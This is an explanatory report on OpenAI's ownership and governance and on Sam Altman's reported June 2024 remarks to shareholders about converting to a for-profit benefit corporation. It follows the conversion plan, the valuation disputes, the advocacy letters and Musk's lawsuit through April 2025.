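# Altman's June 2024 remarks to shareholders on making OpenAI a for-profit benefit corporation

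## How OpenAI was owned and governed before June 2024

On 14 June 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had told some shareholders the company might become a for-profit business that its nonprofit board did not control. *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation Akin to Rivals Anthropic* (Holmes, Mascarenhas and Hornstein, 2024) named one option as a benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Changing legal form was a bigger step for OpenAI than for most start-ups, because a charity controlled it and investors had put in their money on the understanding that this would continue.

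### The charity and the company beneath it

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity incorporated in Delaware. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes its founding certificate, which gives its purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", with the public to benefit from the result. Such a charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose and choose their own successors, so nobody outside the board can vote them out. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general, who supervises charities, has standing to sue them, and Delaware does not let donors sue.

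Donations were not enough to fund what the directors wanted to build. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). So it created a for-profit company under the charity, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Most of the staff moved to the new company and received equity, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

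The charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the legal power to run every entity below it. Next came a holding company that pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and most investors. The holding company was the majority owner of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft directly held a minority interest (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), explains that the charity's board controlled every entity in the chain through the management company, whoever held the economic interests.

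Accounts differ on what Microsoft held. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes it as the owner of 49% of the operating business, while Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes investors in the old structure as entitled only to a share of profits. Neither kind of holding carried a vote on who sat on the nonprofit board, so the difference hardly matters to the question of control.

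Investors accepted those terms partly because they could not invest otherwise. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also advised investors in the paperwork to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". It allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes, and barred those who did from voting on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Having a director appointed by Microsoft would have conflicted with these arrangements. Fried and Reiter think the parent's nonprofit status likely also required that its own directors, or people they appointed, run the business.

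OpenAI also said that licences to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", would benefit the nonprofit and humanity but not investors. The nonprofit's board, whose members investors could not remove, would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI and this exclusion took effect.

### The profit cap, with Microsoft as an example

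The profit cap limited how much each investor could earn. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and for the first round it was 100 times the sum invested, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples for later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk.

Microsoft's cap is less certain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the 100-times figure to Microsoft's $13 billion and gets $1.3 trillion. But Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the initial round and that later investors would have different caps, so $1.3 trillion is better read as an upper estimate than as a known contract term. In planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court three years later, Microsoft set a much lower target of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted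 $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Holmes and colleagues give the order of payment. Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49% of profits up to a cap. On $13 billion invested, the first stage ends when

$$0.75 \times P = 13, \quad \text{so } P \approx 17.3 \text{ billion dollars of profit.}$$

By then about $4.3 billion of profit has gone to everyone else, and Microsoft receives $490 million of each further $1 billion. The cap on Microsoft's total payments is unknown. If it were $92 billion, Microsoft's own target, Microsoft would need another $79 billion to reach it. That would take about $161 billion of further profit, so OpenAI would have to earn about $179 billion in all before the cap applied. With a cap of $1.3 trillion, it would have to earn roughly $2.6 trillion.

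This simplified illustration treats the whole $13 billion as repayable on one set of terms, ignores other investors' caps, and holds Microsoft's cap constant, although it was due to rise every year. It still gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion in June 2024, so even the first stage required profits equal to about five years of sales at that rate. The nonprofit's claim on the excess would be worth an enormous amount if OpenAI did what its founders said it might, but nothing if the company did merely well.

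### What a public benefit corporation is

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose shareholders ordinarily elect the board. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors, unlike those of a conventional corporation, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate.

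That duty is hard to enforce. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. At OpenAI's $86 billion valuation of June 2024, 2% would have come to about $1.7 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. If shareholders do sue, the legal standard is generous to directors. A director's decision stands if it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report.

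Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor at Tulane, said in an explainer carried by the Cyprus Mail that the only reason to choose the PBC form is the declaration it makes to the public, and that it "doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it". She added that, in practice, shareholders decide how closely a PBC keeps to its mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) are more critical in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, arguing that a company can use the public interest as a pretext and that neither its statement of purpose nor its duty to disclose will do much to restrain it.

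Those who favour the form reply that it changes what directors may lawfully do. OpenAI, which has since adopted it, says in *Our structure* that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its stated mission and consider all stakeholders. A July 2026 court ruling lends them some support. MPower Financing, a student lender organized as a PBC, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that would raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that directors who hand over control must get the best price available. That is the rule for ordinary Delaware corporations. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that it does not bind PBC directors, who have other interests to balance, and dismissed the case (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

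The benefit corporation form does have legal effect, since the ruling protects directors who accept less money. But the ruling gives nobody a way to make directors accept less money for the sake of the mission, and the MPower shareholders never challenged how the board had weighed the public benefit. Lipton has the stronger argument on enforcement. The advocates' best argument is that a board that already wants to put safety before profit can do so with less fear of its own investors.

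OpenAI's old structure imposed a stronger duty on directors than a public benefit corporation (PBC) does. Under the 2019 rules, if releasing a very profitable but possibly dangerous model would harm the mission, the directors had to hold it back, and investors had agreed in advance to bear the loss. The directors of a PBC could release the model or hold it back, and the law would protect either decision provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring, made this loss of a mission-first duty one of its main objections. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that Delaware wrote the statute for businesses adding a public purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven body using it to legitimize profit. Becoming a PBC adds an obligation for a company that has only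 shareholders, but it can remove one from a company controlled by a charity unless the company adds something to the standard form, as OpenAI eventually did with the special Class N shares through which its nonprofit appoints the directors.

### Why the charity could not just let go

OpenAI's directors had no power to give the business to investors. Charitable assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes, whatever the board decides. Aprill and colleagues find that this constraint applies both to dissolving the charity and to rewriting its purposes. Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes. Federal tax law requires a Delaware charity's certificate to provide that, if the charity closes, any assets left after its debts go to another charity or to government for public use. Regulators must typically be notified as well.

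The rule exists because donors gave money, and the public gave up tax revenue, in reliance on a promise about how the organization would use its property. If directors could later turn that property into private wealth, people could start companies cheaply by founding them as charities. A charity may still sell a business or give up control of one, but it must receive fair value and keep using the proceeds for its charitable purpose.

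Fair value included the nonprofit's control of OpenAI as well as its share of future profits, which was itself hard to price. Someone who buys a whole company normally pays more per share than someone who buys a few shares, because the buyer can then choose the directors and set the strategy. This extra amount, called the control premium, is often 20% to 40% in ordinary takeovers. If OpenAI's nonprofit had accepted payment only for its profit rights, the investors would have gained control without paying for it.

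A percentage taken from ordinary takeovers probably does not fit OpenAI. A commercial buyer values control for the profits it can add, but the nonprofit's purpose was to see that AI benefits the public. Control let it stop a product or dismiss a chief executive at one of the companies most likely to build AGI. Without that control, a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could fund a great deal of research but would have no say in what OpenAI releases.

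### The firing of November 2023

The board used that power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, by far the largest outside investor, learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement.

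Investors and most of the senior managers pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. According to Fried and Reiter, one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That position was defensible under the 2019 documents. But almost all the employees threatened to leave, with jobs at Microsoft open to them, and Altman was back as chief executive within days. Most of the directors who had fired him soon left the board.

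Scholars still disagree about who behaved badly. Aprill and colleagues think the directors were doing a charity board's job when they acted on their belief that they could no longer supervise their chief executive. Fried and Reiter think the directors were unaccountable and nearly wiped out the investors. They also think the directors damaged their own cause, since several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on the staff, whose equity gave them a large personal interest in continuing the company's commercial plans.

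Investors saw that a handful of people they had not chosen and could not remove had nearly destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion. A staff revolt saved the company, not any right the investors held. Holmes and colleagues write that the affair exposed the structure's "fragility" to shareholders, including Microsoft. Seven months later, Microsoft had a non-voting observer at the nonprofit board's meetings.

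## What Altman told shareholders in June 2024 and how people responded

On 29 May 2024 Amir Efrati and Wayne Ma of The Information, citing one person who had spoken to Altman, reported that he had privately discussed making OpenAI a for-profit corporation. They added that some investors wanted him to have equity. Their article was mainly about Altman's growing power and his deal to put OpenAI's technology into Apple's products. In *Is Siri About to Get a ChatGPT Brain Transplant?*, Siegler quoted the passage on OpenAI's corporate form and then wrote about Apple.

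The original report cited only one person who said Altman had discussed the idea. MacDailyNews' *Sam Altman tightens grip over OpenAI as he inks major deal* (2024) went further, reprinting a New York Post story of 30 May that described Altman as already "moving full steam ahead" with an overhaul of the nonprofit structure. The Decoder's *Apple's OpenAI deal reportedly fixed* (2024) stayed closer to the original report, describing Altman as "said to be considering" making OpenAI a regular company.

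### The article of 14 June

Holmes and colleagues published their article at 5:09 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 14 June. Their source was one unnamed person who heard Altman's comments. According to this person, Altman told some shareholders that OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit business that the nonprofit board would not control. He also said one scenario the board was considering was a for-profit benefit corporation, the form used by Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The reporters do not quote Altman's words, name the shareholders or describe the occasion.

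They also don't give a date, writing only that Altman spoke "recently", which could mean that week or some weeks earlier. Sohail's *OpenAI May Shift Strategies And Become A For-Profit Organization* puts the remarks in the week of 10 June, but the article gives no support for that. Sohail may have mistaken the week of publication for the week of the meeting.

The May and June articles may rely on the same source. Each cites a single unnamed person, and The Information lists Efrati, who co-wrote the first, as a fourth author of the second. Better support came from OpenAI, which did not dispute the account, and later from Altman himself. Hays (2024), in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*, reported in September that Altman had told employees to expect the change the following year.

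Altman's reported remark combined a new legal form with the end of nonprofit control. OpenAI could have become a benefit corporation and kept the nonprofit in charge, because a charity can be a benefit corporation's controlling shareholder. The article's first sentence is about control, and its second mentions the benefit corporation as one possibility.

Most of the article's other points came from people other than Altman:

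| Point in the article | Who it came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI might become a for-profit outside the nonprofit board's control | Altman, according to one listener |
| A benefit corporation was one scenario | Altman, according to the same listener |
| The talks were "fluid" and the directors might choose something else | The reporters, who cite nobody |
| OpenAI would keep a connection to the original nonprofit | The reporters, who cite nobody |
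| The change could allow a stock listing, end the profit caps and make fundraising easier | The reporters' own reasoning |
| Altman could receive equity | The reporters' own reasoning, though investors had been pushing for it |
| Microsoft could gain a board seat and votes | One Microsoft executive |
| The nonprofit would probably have to sell part of its interest | Jonathan Storper, a lawyer |

### What the change could have made possible

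A conventional share structure would have made it easier to list OpenAI on a stock exchange, and investors could then have recovered their roughly $14 billion sooner. OpenAI's private valuation was $86 billion. The Information reported on 12 June that Altman had told staff annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) had reached $3.4 billion. It had been $1.6 billion in late 2023.

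Some current investors nevertheless saw little pressure for OpenAI to go public, because it could keep letting employees and others sell their shares to private buyers, as SpaceX and the payments company Stripe do. Employees had cashed out more than $800 million in two such sales over the previous year. But the money from these sales goes to the sellers, so private sales don't meet OpenAI's own need for capital.

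Altman had said OpenAI might need up to $100 billion, more than the company was then worth and about seven times what investors had supplied so far. Holmes and colleagues thought a new structure could make it easier to raise such sums.

They were more tentative about the profit caps, writing that a new structure "theoretically could remove" them. Of the changes in the article, this one had the clearest loser, the nonprofit, because its claim on profits above the caps would have passed to investors.

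Altman had taken no equity when he set up the for-profit company, because he wanted to limit the number of directors who held shares. Now he could receive a large equity stake. Investors told the reporters privately that they preferred him to have one, because without it he had more reason to spend his time on other projects and on his investments in other AI companies. That argument is reasonable for an investor but weaker for the charity, because shares would tie Altman's wealth to OpenAI's profits, and he was one of the directors who would decide whether the charity gave up control.

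Some senior Microsoft executives who dealt with OpenAI had favoured turning it into a full for-profit for years before Altman's remarks. One of them told the reporters that this could bring Microsoft a board seat and shareholder votes. At the time, no outside investor had a seat on the eight-member nonprofit board. Microsoft declined to comment. Nothing in the article indicates that Altman had offered Microsoft the seat or the votes, and both would have depended on the terms of a deal.

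### How the nonprofit could lose control

Jonathan Storper, a partner at the San Francisco law firm Hanson Bridgett, helped draft California's benefit corporation law in 2012. He told Holmes and colleagues that the nonprofit would likely have to sell at least part of its stake in a new benefit corporation to end its control over it.

His point follows from the change in legal form. In a benefit corporation, shareholders, rather than the nonprofit's management company, would normally have control. But the nonprofit also had a stake, and before Microsoft invested, it had contributed more capital than any other single shareholder. If the conversion turned that stake into a majority of the voting shares, the nonprofit would still choose the new company's directors and so keep control.

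The size of the nonprofit's stake was not public. Suppose, for illustration, that it held 60% of the votes in a company worth $86 billion. Selling shares worth $8.6 billion would bring it down to half the votes, and selling any more would leave it with a minority. The reporters did not expect it to have trouble finding buyers, since smaller investors were already clamouring for OpenAI shares. The proceeds would go to the nonprofit.

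Fundraising could have the same effect without any sale by the nonprofit. If OpenAI issued new voting shares worth $N$ billion at the same valuation, the nonprofit's share of the votes would become

$$\frac{0.6 \times 86}{86 + N}.$$

The nonprofit's share falls to one half when $N$ is 17.2. If OpenAI raised the full $100 billion this way, the nonprofit would hold about 28%. A higher valuation would reduce the dilution, but a charity with no money to buy new shares could hardly keep a majority if OpenAI raised as much as Altman had in mind.

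Storper had good reason to say "likely", because voting power doesn't have to match ownership. The nonprofit could keep all its shares but accept that they carry no votes, or it could hold a small stake with special rights to appoint directors. Whether it kept control would depend on the terms its board agreed to, and in June 2024 nobody outside the company knew what terms the board was considering.

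### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that the company was working with its board to be "best positioned to succeed in our mission", and added, "The nonprofit is core to our mission and will continue to exist." When Reuters asked, OpenAI gave a shorter statement that ended with the same sentence.

Neither version denies that Altman had made the remarks, and neither mentions control. A charity can exist without controlling a company. It could hold a minority of the shares, collect dividends and make grants while other shareholders elected the directors who decide which AI models to release. A report by the German technology news site heise online, *OpenAI*, immediately pointed out that the nonprofit's survival did not mean it would "retain the same control". Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become a For-Profit Corporation Like xAI, Anthropic* asked whether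 the reply was "a classic non-denial denial".

The suspicion was fair. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI was considering a plan that would keep the nonprofit but give it a minority stake, as Fortune (2024) recounted. Under such a plan OpenAI could keep its June promise and still end nonprofit control. In OpenAI's defence, the directors had not decided anything in June, and a spokesperson could hardly announce the result of unfinished talks. The statement also ruled out closing the charity, though it left every other outcome open.

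### Press coverage and commentary

Reuters published a summary the same evening and updated it overnight. *OpenAI CEO says company could become for-profit corporation, The Information reports* (2024), by Tanna and Mishra, attributed the claims to The Information, kept the warning that the talks were fluid and added OpenAI's reply. The reply was the only new reporting in the follow-up coverage, which otherwise repeated the same anonymous account.

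Some retellings introduced mistakes. Verdict attributed to Altman the reporters' own statement that the talks were fluid. Xataka On's *Sam Altman Is Reportedly Considering Transforming OpenAI Into a For-Profit Company* named the board instead of shareholders as his audience. It also called the possible new form a "B Corp", which is a private certification that a company can hold without being a benefit corporation in law. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Could Become a For-Profit Business* opened by saying that OpenAI's days as a nonprofit "could be numbered". The Decoder's *OpenAI discusses a for-profit future that could give Microsoft more control* took its headline from one executive's view of a possible benefit.

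Beyond these summaries, there was little immediate reaction. The Slashdot item drew 23 comments, most of them cynical about Altman's motives. One reader raised the central legal question of why, if this was allowed, every start-up would not begin as a nonprofit and later sell itself to its founders for a nominal sum. The fair-value rule forbids such a sale, but few people were yet asking what fair value would be.

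Critics of OpenAI were focused on other issues that month. *OpenAI #8*, Zvi's long commentary on the company's troubles, covered the firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an open letter of 4 June in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection when they warn about risks. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, had just left OpenAI and wrote separately that he feared its board could not effectively control the for-profit subsidiary. None of this was a response to Altman's remarks, which became public ten days after the letter, but it helps explain why the reaction to them was quiet. People who already doubted that the nonprofit could restrain the company had less reason to be shocked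 that the nonprofit might formally give up that role.

### Public Citizen's letters

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised the most detailed objections. It had been writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, since January. Its first letter, on 9 January, asked whether the nonprofit still operated independently, given how Altman had returned after his dismissal. In a second letter, on 5 March, the group's president, Robert Weissman, drew attention to the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund that Altman turned out to own personally. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, and Altman gave up his ownership that month.

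The third letter is dated June 2024, with no day given, and does not appear to be a reply to the 14 June article. Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, cites nothing later than 5 June. He mentions "ongoing reports" that OpenAI was thinking of abandoning its nonprofit status and giving Altman shares, citing The Information's article of 29 May.

Weissman mainly claimed that the for-profit company already controlled the charity that was meant to control it. He cited Jan Leike, who had co-led the long-term safety team and resigned in May, complaining that his researchers were "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Weissman also cited Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. She had said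 on a podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures.

Leike's and Toner's statements are good evidence that the board supervised the company poorly. Leike had direct knowledge of his team's resources, and Toner of what the board knew, though she was also defending her decision to fire Altman. Their statements do not quite establish that the charity had abandoned its purpose, since directors can fail to oversee a business even when they intend to. Weissman's complaint about ChatGPT's new human-sounding voice is weaker evidence, and he conceded that by itself it proved nothing about nonprofit purpose.

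Weissman also cited Altman's outside interests as a reason for the attorney general to investigate. OpenAI paid Altman $65,000 a year, and he had holdings worth at least $2.8 billion in other companies, some of which did business with OpenAI. He chaired Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up in which he had invested $375 million. OpenAI was discussing buying electricity from Helion, although Altman had reportedly recused himself from those talks. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit, the value of his Reddit stake rose by $69 million. Investors, however, saw holdings like these as a reason to give Altman a share of OpenAI.

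Weissman argued that if the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, California law required it to dissolve and transfer its assets to another charity, perhaps a foundation for AI ethics and safety. Altman's scenario and Weissman's would both have removed OpenAI's business from the existing board's control, but they differed over what the public should receive in return. Weissman therefore asked Bonta to start valuing the nonprofit's assets immediately, including its power over the for-profit as well as any shares. Public Citizen's press release, *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, cited OpenAI's $86 billion valuation alongside that request but did not estimate the value of the nonprofit's control.

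It did so in a fourth letter, on 30 September, after Reuters had reported a plan to remove nonprofit control. Public Citizen (2024) started from the $150 billion valuation that investors were then discussing and applied a control premium of 20%, the low end of what it took to be the normal range:

$$0.20 \times 150 = 30 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

The same method gives $17.2 billion on June's valuation. Weissman thought $30 billion was too low. He argued that control was worth more to new owners than in an ordinary takeover because they would redirect the company from a public mission to profit. He also thought the nonprofit deserved separate payment for its right to profits above the caps. However, the $150 billion valuation is a poor base for this estimate because investors were reportedly offering it only if the caps were removed. It already included some of the value that the nonprofit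 was being asked to give up, so $30 billion is better treated as a starting point for negotiation than as an appraisal.

Weissman cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. It was a nonprofit health insurer that had moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary. The state intervened, and more than $3.2 billion went to charitable health foundations. But money would not replace the nonprofit's say over artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Weissman also proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent panel of experts, which would define AGI and receive reports on the company's progress twice a year. If the panel found that OpenAI had built AGI, he saw a "strong argument" for transferring the technology to the State of California. At a minimum, OpenAI would have to license it free of charge to California and the federal government, which could pass it on to users able to guarantee its safe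 use. Weissman admitted that the idea was "unorthodox and complicated", and that there was no agreed definition of AGI and no regulatory system to manage it.

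## The conversion plan and its opponents, July 2024 to April 2025

By September 2024, OpenAI's directors were weighing the change that Altman had described to shareholders in June. A news report excerpted in UCLA Law's *OpenAI looks to convert from nonprofit roots and become for-profit company* cited an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said the board was considering a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to other reports, Altman would receive 7% of the company, which he denied. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit board, said the directors had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not discussed specific figures or made any decisions, according to Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*.

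Equity for Altman would have complicated the board's legal position. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at Venable, told Beaty that regulators often defer to a charity's directors as long as none of them stands to gain from the deal, and Altman was a director. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school and co-wrote *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in late 2024 that she thought Altman could present his case but had to stay out of the board's discussion and vote. That left the decision to the other directors, most of whom had joined within the past year, after the board that fired him broke up.

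### The investors' conditions

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion in June. Chan Loui told Wiblin that OpenAI had two years to complete the conversion or it would have to return the money, which put the deadline in October 2026.

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank obtained a similar right in the next round, in spring 2025. It invested $30 billion and could claw back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025). SoftBank's deadline was earlier, at the end of 2025. Together the two deals made $16.6 billion depend on a restructuring that the nonprofit's directors had not yet approved. The nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022.

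The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI acknowledged such terms. Investors in its latest rounds had "insisted on conditions" that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure". Taylor reportedly testified in May 2026 that the restructuring was a condition of the investments by SoftBank and by Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm. The report, JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, is a weak source because it comes from a minor outlet, paraphrases Taylor and puts one of Musk's actions in the wrong year. But it is consistent with the filing, which describes the same kind of condition without naming the investors.

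Wiblin compared the two-year deadline to holding the business hostage. A charity that sells assets to insiders is supposed to negotiate at arm's length, with each side looking after its own interests and free to refuse the deal. OpenAI's nonprofit could refuse only at great cost, because repaying $6.6 billion would have taken about two years of revenue at the June 2024 rate. Chan Loui described the company as short of cash despite its valuation.

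These terms are good evidence that investors wanted a change, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice, because part of the pressure came from contracts it had signed itself. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out whether the board had formally approved a funding round with such conditions and, if so, what information it had at the time.

### The plan of 27 December 2024

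OpenAI's post *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* proposed turning the for-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the for-profit for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

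The post says that the PBC "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and describes no power for the nonprofit over the PBC beyond owning shares. It does not say outright that the nonprofit would lose control.

OpenAI wanted to convert mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later the largest technology companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that under the existing structure the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business.

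Chan Loui had already told Wiblin that she thought a nonprofit without control would resemble an ordinary corporate foundation, making grants without "the inside track to guide the work that's being done". The loss was greater because the post did not include AI safety among the nonprofit's causes. Not for Private Gain later described the proposed charity as having no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

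The post left out several important terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags", including the lack of information on how votes would be divided. He also worried that having a rich charity alongside it would give the PBC an excuse to become a "normal company", when the original mission should govern the PBC's own decisions on pricing and safety. The post mentioned the profit caps only when describing the 2019 structure, with no explanation of what would happen to them, and omitted the rule that prevented investors from having AGI. Fortune (2024) predicted that both the caps and the rule would change.

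### What the nonprofit would be paid

In October Taylor had promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". Chan Loui had heard estimates of that value ranging from $37 billion, for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI's intellectual property, to about $80 billion, roughly half the October valuation. She thought the higher figure was too generous if it ignored other owners' claims, but possibly fairer given that the nonprofit would be paid mostly in shares.

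The hardest part to price was the right to profits above the caps. Wiblin gave an invented example in which OpenAI has a 99% chance of never reaching the caps and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion. The nonprofit's claim is then worth roughly

$$0.01 \times 100 = 1 \text{ trillion dollars.}$$

Nobody knew whether 1% was the right figure, and small changes in it change the answer by hundreds of billions. Chan Loui looked instead at the investors' behaviour, arguing that they would hardly have negotiated to remove the caps if they had thought they would never reach them.

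Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed it should also receive a premium for giving up control, but OpenAI's public statements did not commit to one. Not for Private Gain quotes OpenAI as saying that the nonprofit would exchange its "current economic interest" for shares, and concludes that the nonprofit might get nothing for giving up control. The valuation was unfinished, so the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion.

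The form of payment also mattered, because owners of private companies often can't sell their shares freely for years. Wiblin argued that a charity meant to influence the arrival of AGI needs to spend money before then, so a fortune it couldn't touch for a decade would be of little use. Chan Loui favoured a mix of cash and shares, some with voting rights, so that the nonprofit would keep at least some influence. The December post promised shares but did not mention cash or voting rights.

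### Musk's lawsuit and his bid

Elon Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI of breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit. Late in the year he asked the court to block the conversion while the case was pending (Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*).

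Donors ordinarily have no standing to enforce a charity's purpose, and Chan Loui explained that Musk relied on the claim that OpenAI had misled him personally. His case was therefore narrower than the public debate about it, and a judge could find that OpenAI had promised Musk nothing without deciding whether the conversion was lawful. Musk also had a conflict of interest in defending the charity, since his company xAI competed with OpenAI.

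On 10 February 2025 Musk and several for-profit investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The price was $97.4 billion (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*). Taylor's board at OpenAI turned the offer down. He had dealt with a Musk takeover before, at Twitter (Meyer, 2025, *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*). He later testified that a group of for-profit investors trying to acquire the nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

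Taylor had a point about Musk's consistency, but the price was still awkward for OpenAI. Wiblin had suggested a few months earlier that one way to value control would be to imagine an auction open to Google, Microsoft and governments, and now there was an actual bidder. Set against the estimates that Chan Loui had heard, the offer implied very different premiums:

| Estimated value of the nonprofit's interest | Musk's offer exceeds it by | Implied premium |
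|---|---|---|
| $37 billion | $60.4 billion | 163% |
| $80 billion | $17.4 billion | 22% |

The second figure is within the normal range for a takeover, while the first is several times higher. Neither measures the price of control alone, because the bid also covered the nonprofit's profit rights and the estimates were already out of date. By April OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion, and half of that would have been well above Musk's offer. Altman suggested that Musk was only trying to slow down a competitor, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

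Musk's bid made a low price harder to defend. If the directors had given up control for shares worth $40 billion, they would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they had refused more than twice that amount in February. They could answer that a charity need not sell to the highest bidder, particularly one it does not trust with AGI. That is a good reason to refuse Musk, but it also suggests that control was worth more to the mission than money, as opponents of the December plan argued.

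Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 to halt the conversion because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But she offered an early trial on the claims about the conversion, and wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause serious and irreparable harm if Musk could prove that his donations had created a charitable trust. The ruling let OpenAI proceed but did not approve the plan. The trial followed in spring 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

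### The letters of April 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not have Musk's problem with standing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) says the office had been investigating for a year and a half, first the original plan and then its replacement. That puts the start in about spring 2024, before Altman's remarks became public. Delaware had also written to OpenAI that it needed to review the conversion. Opponents who could not sue therefore wrote to the two attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings.

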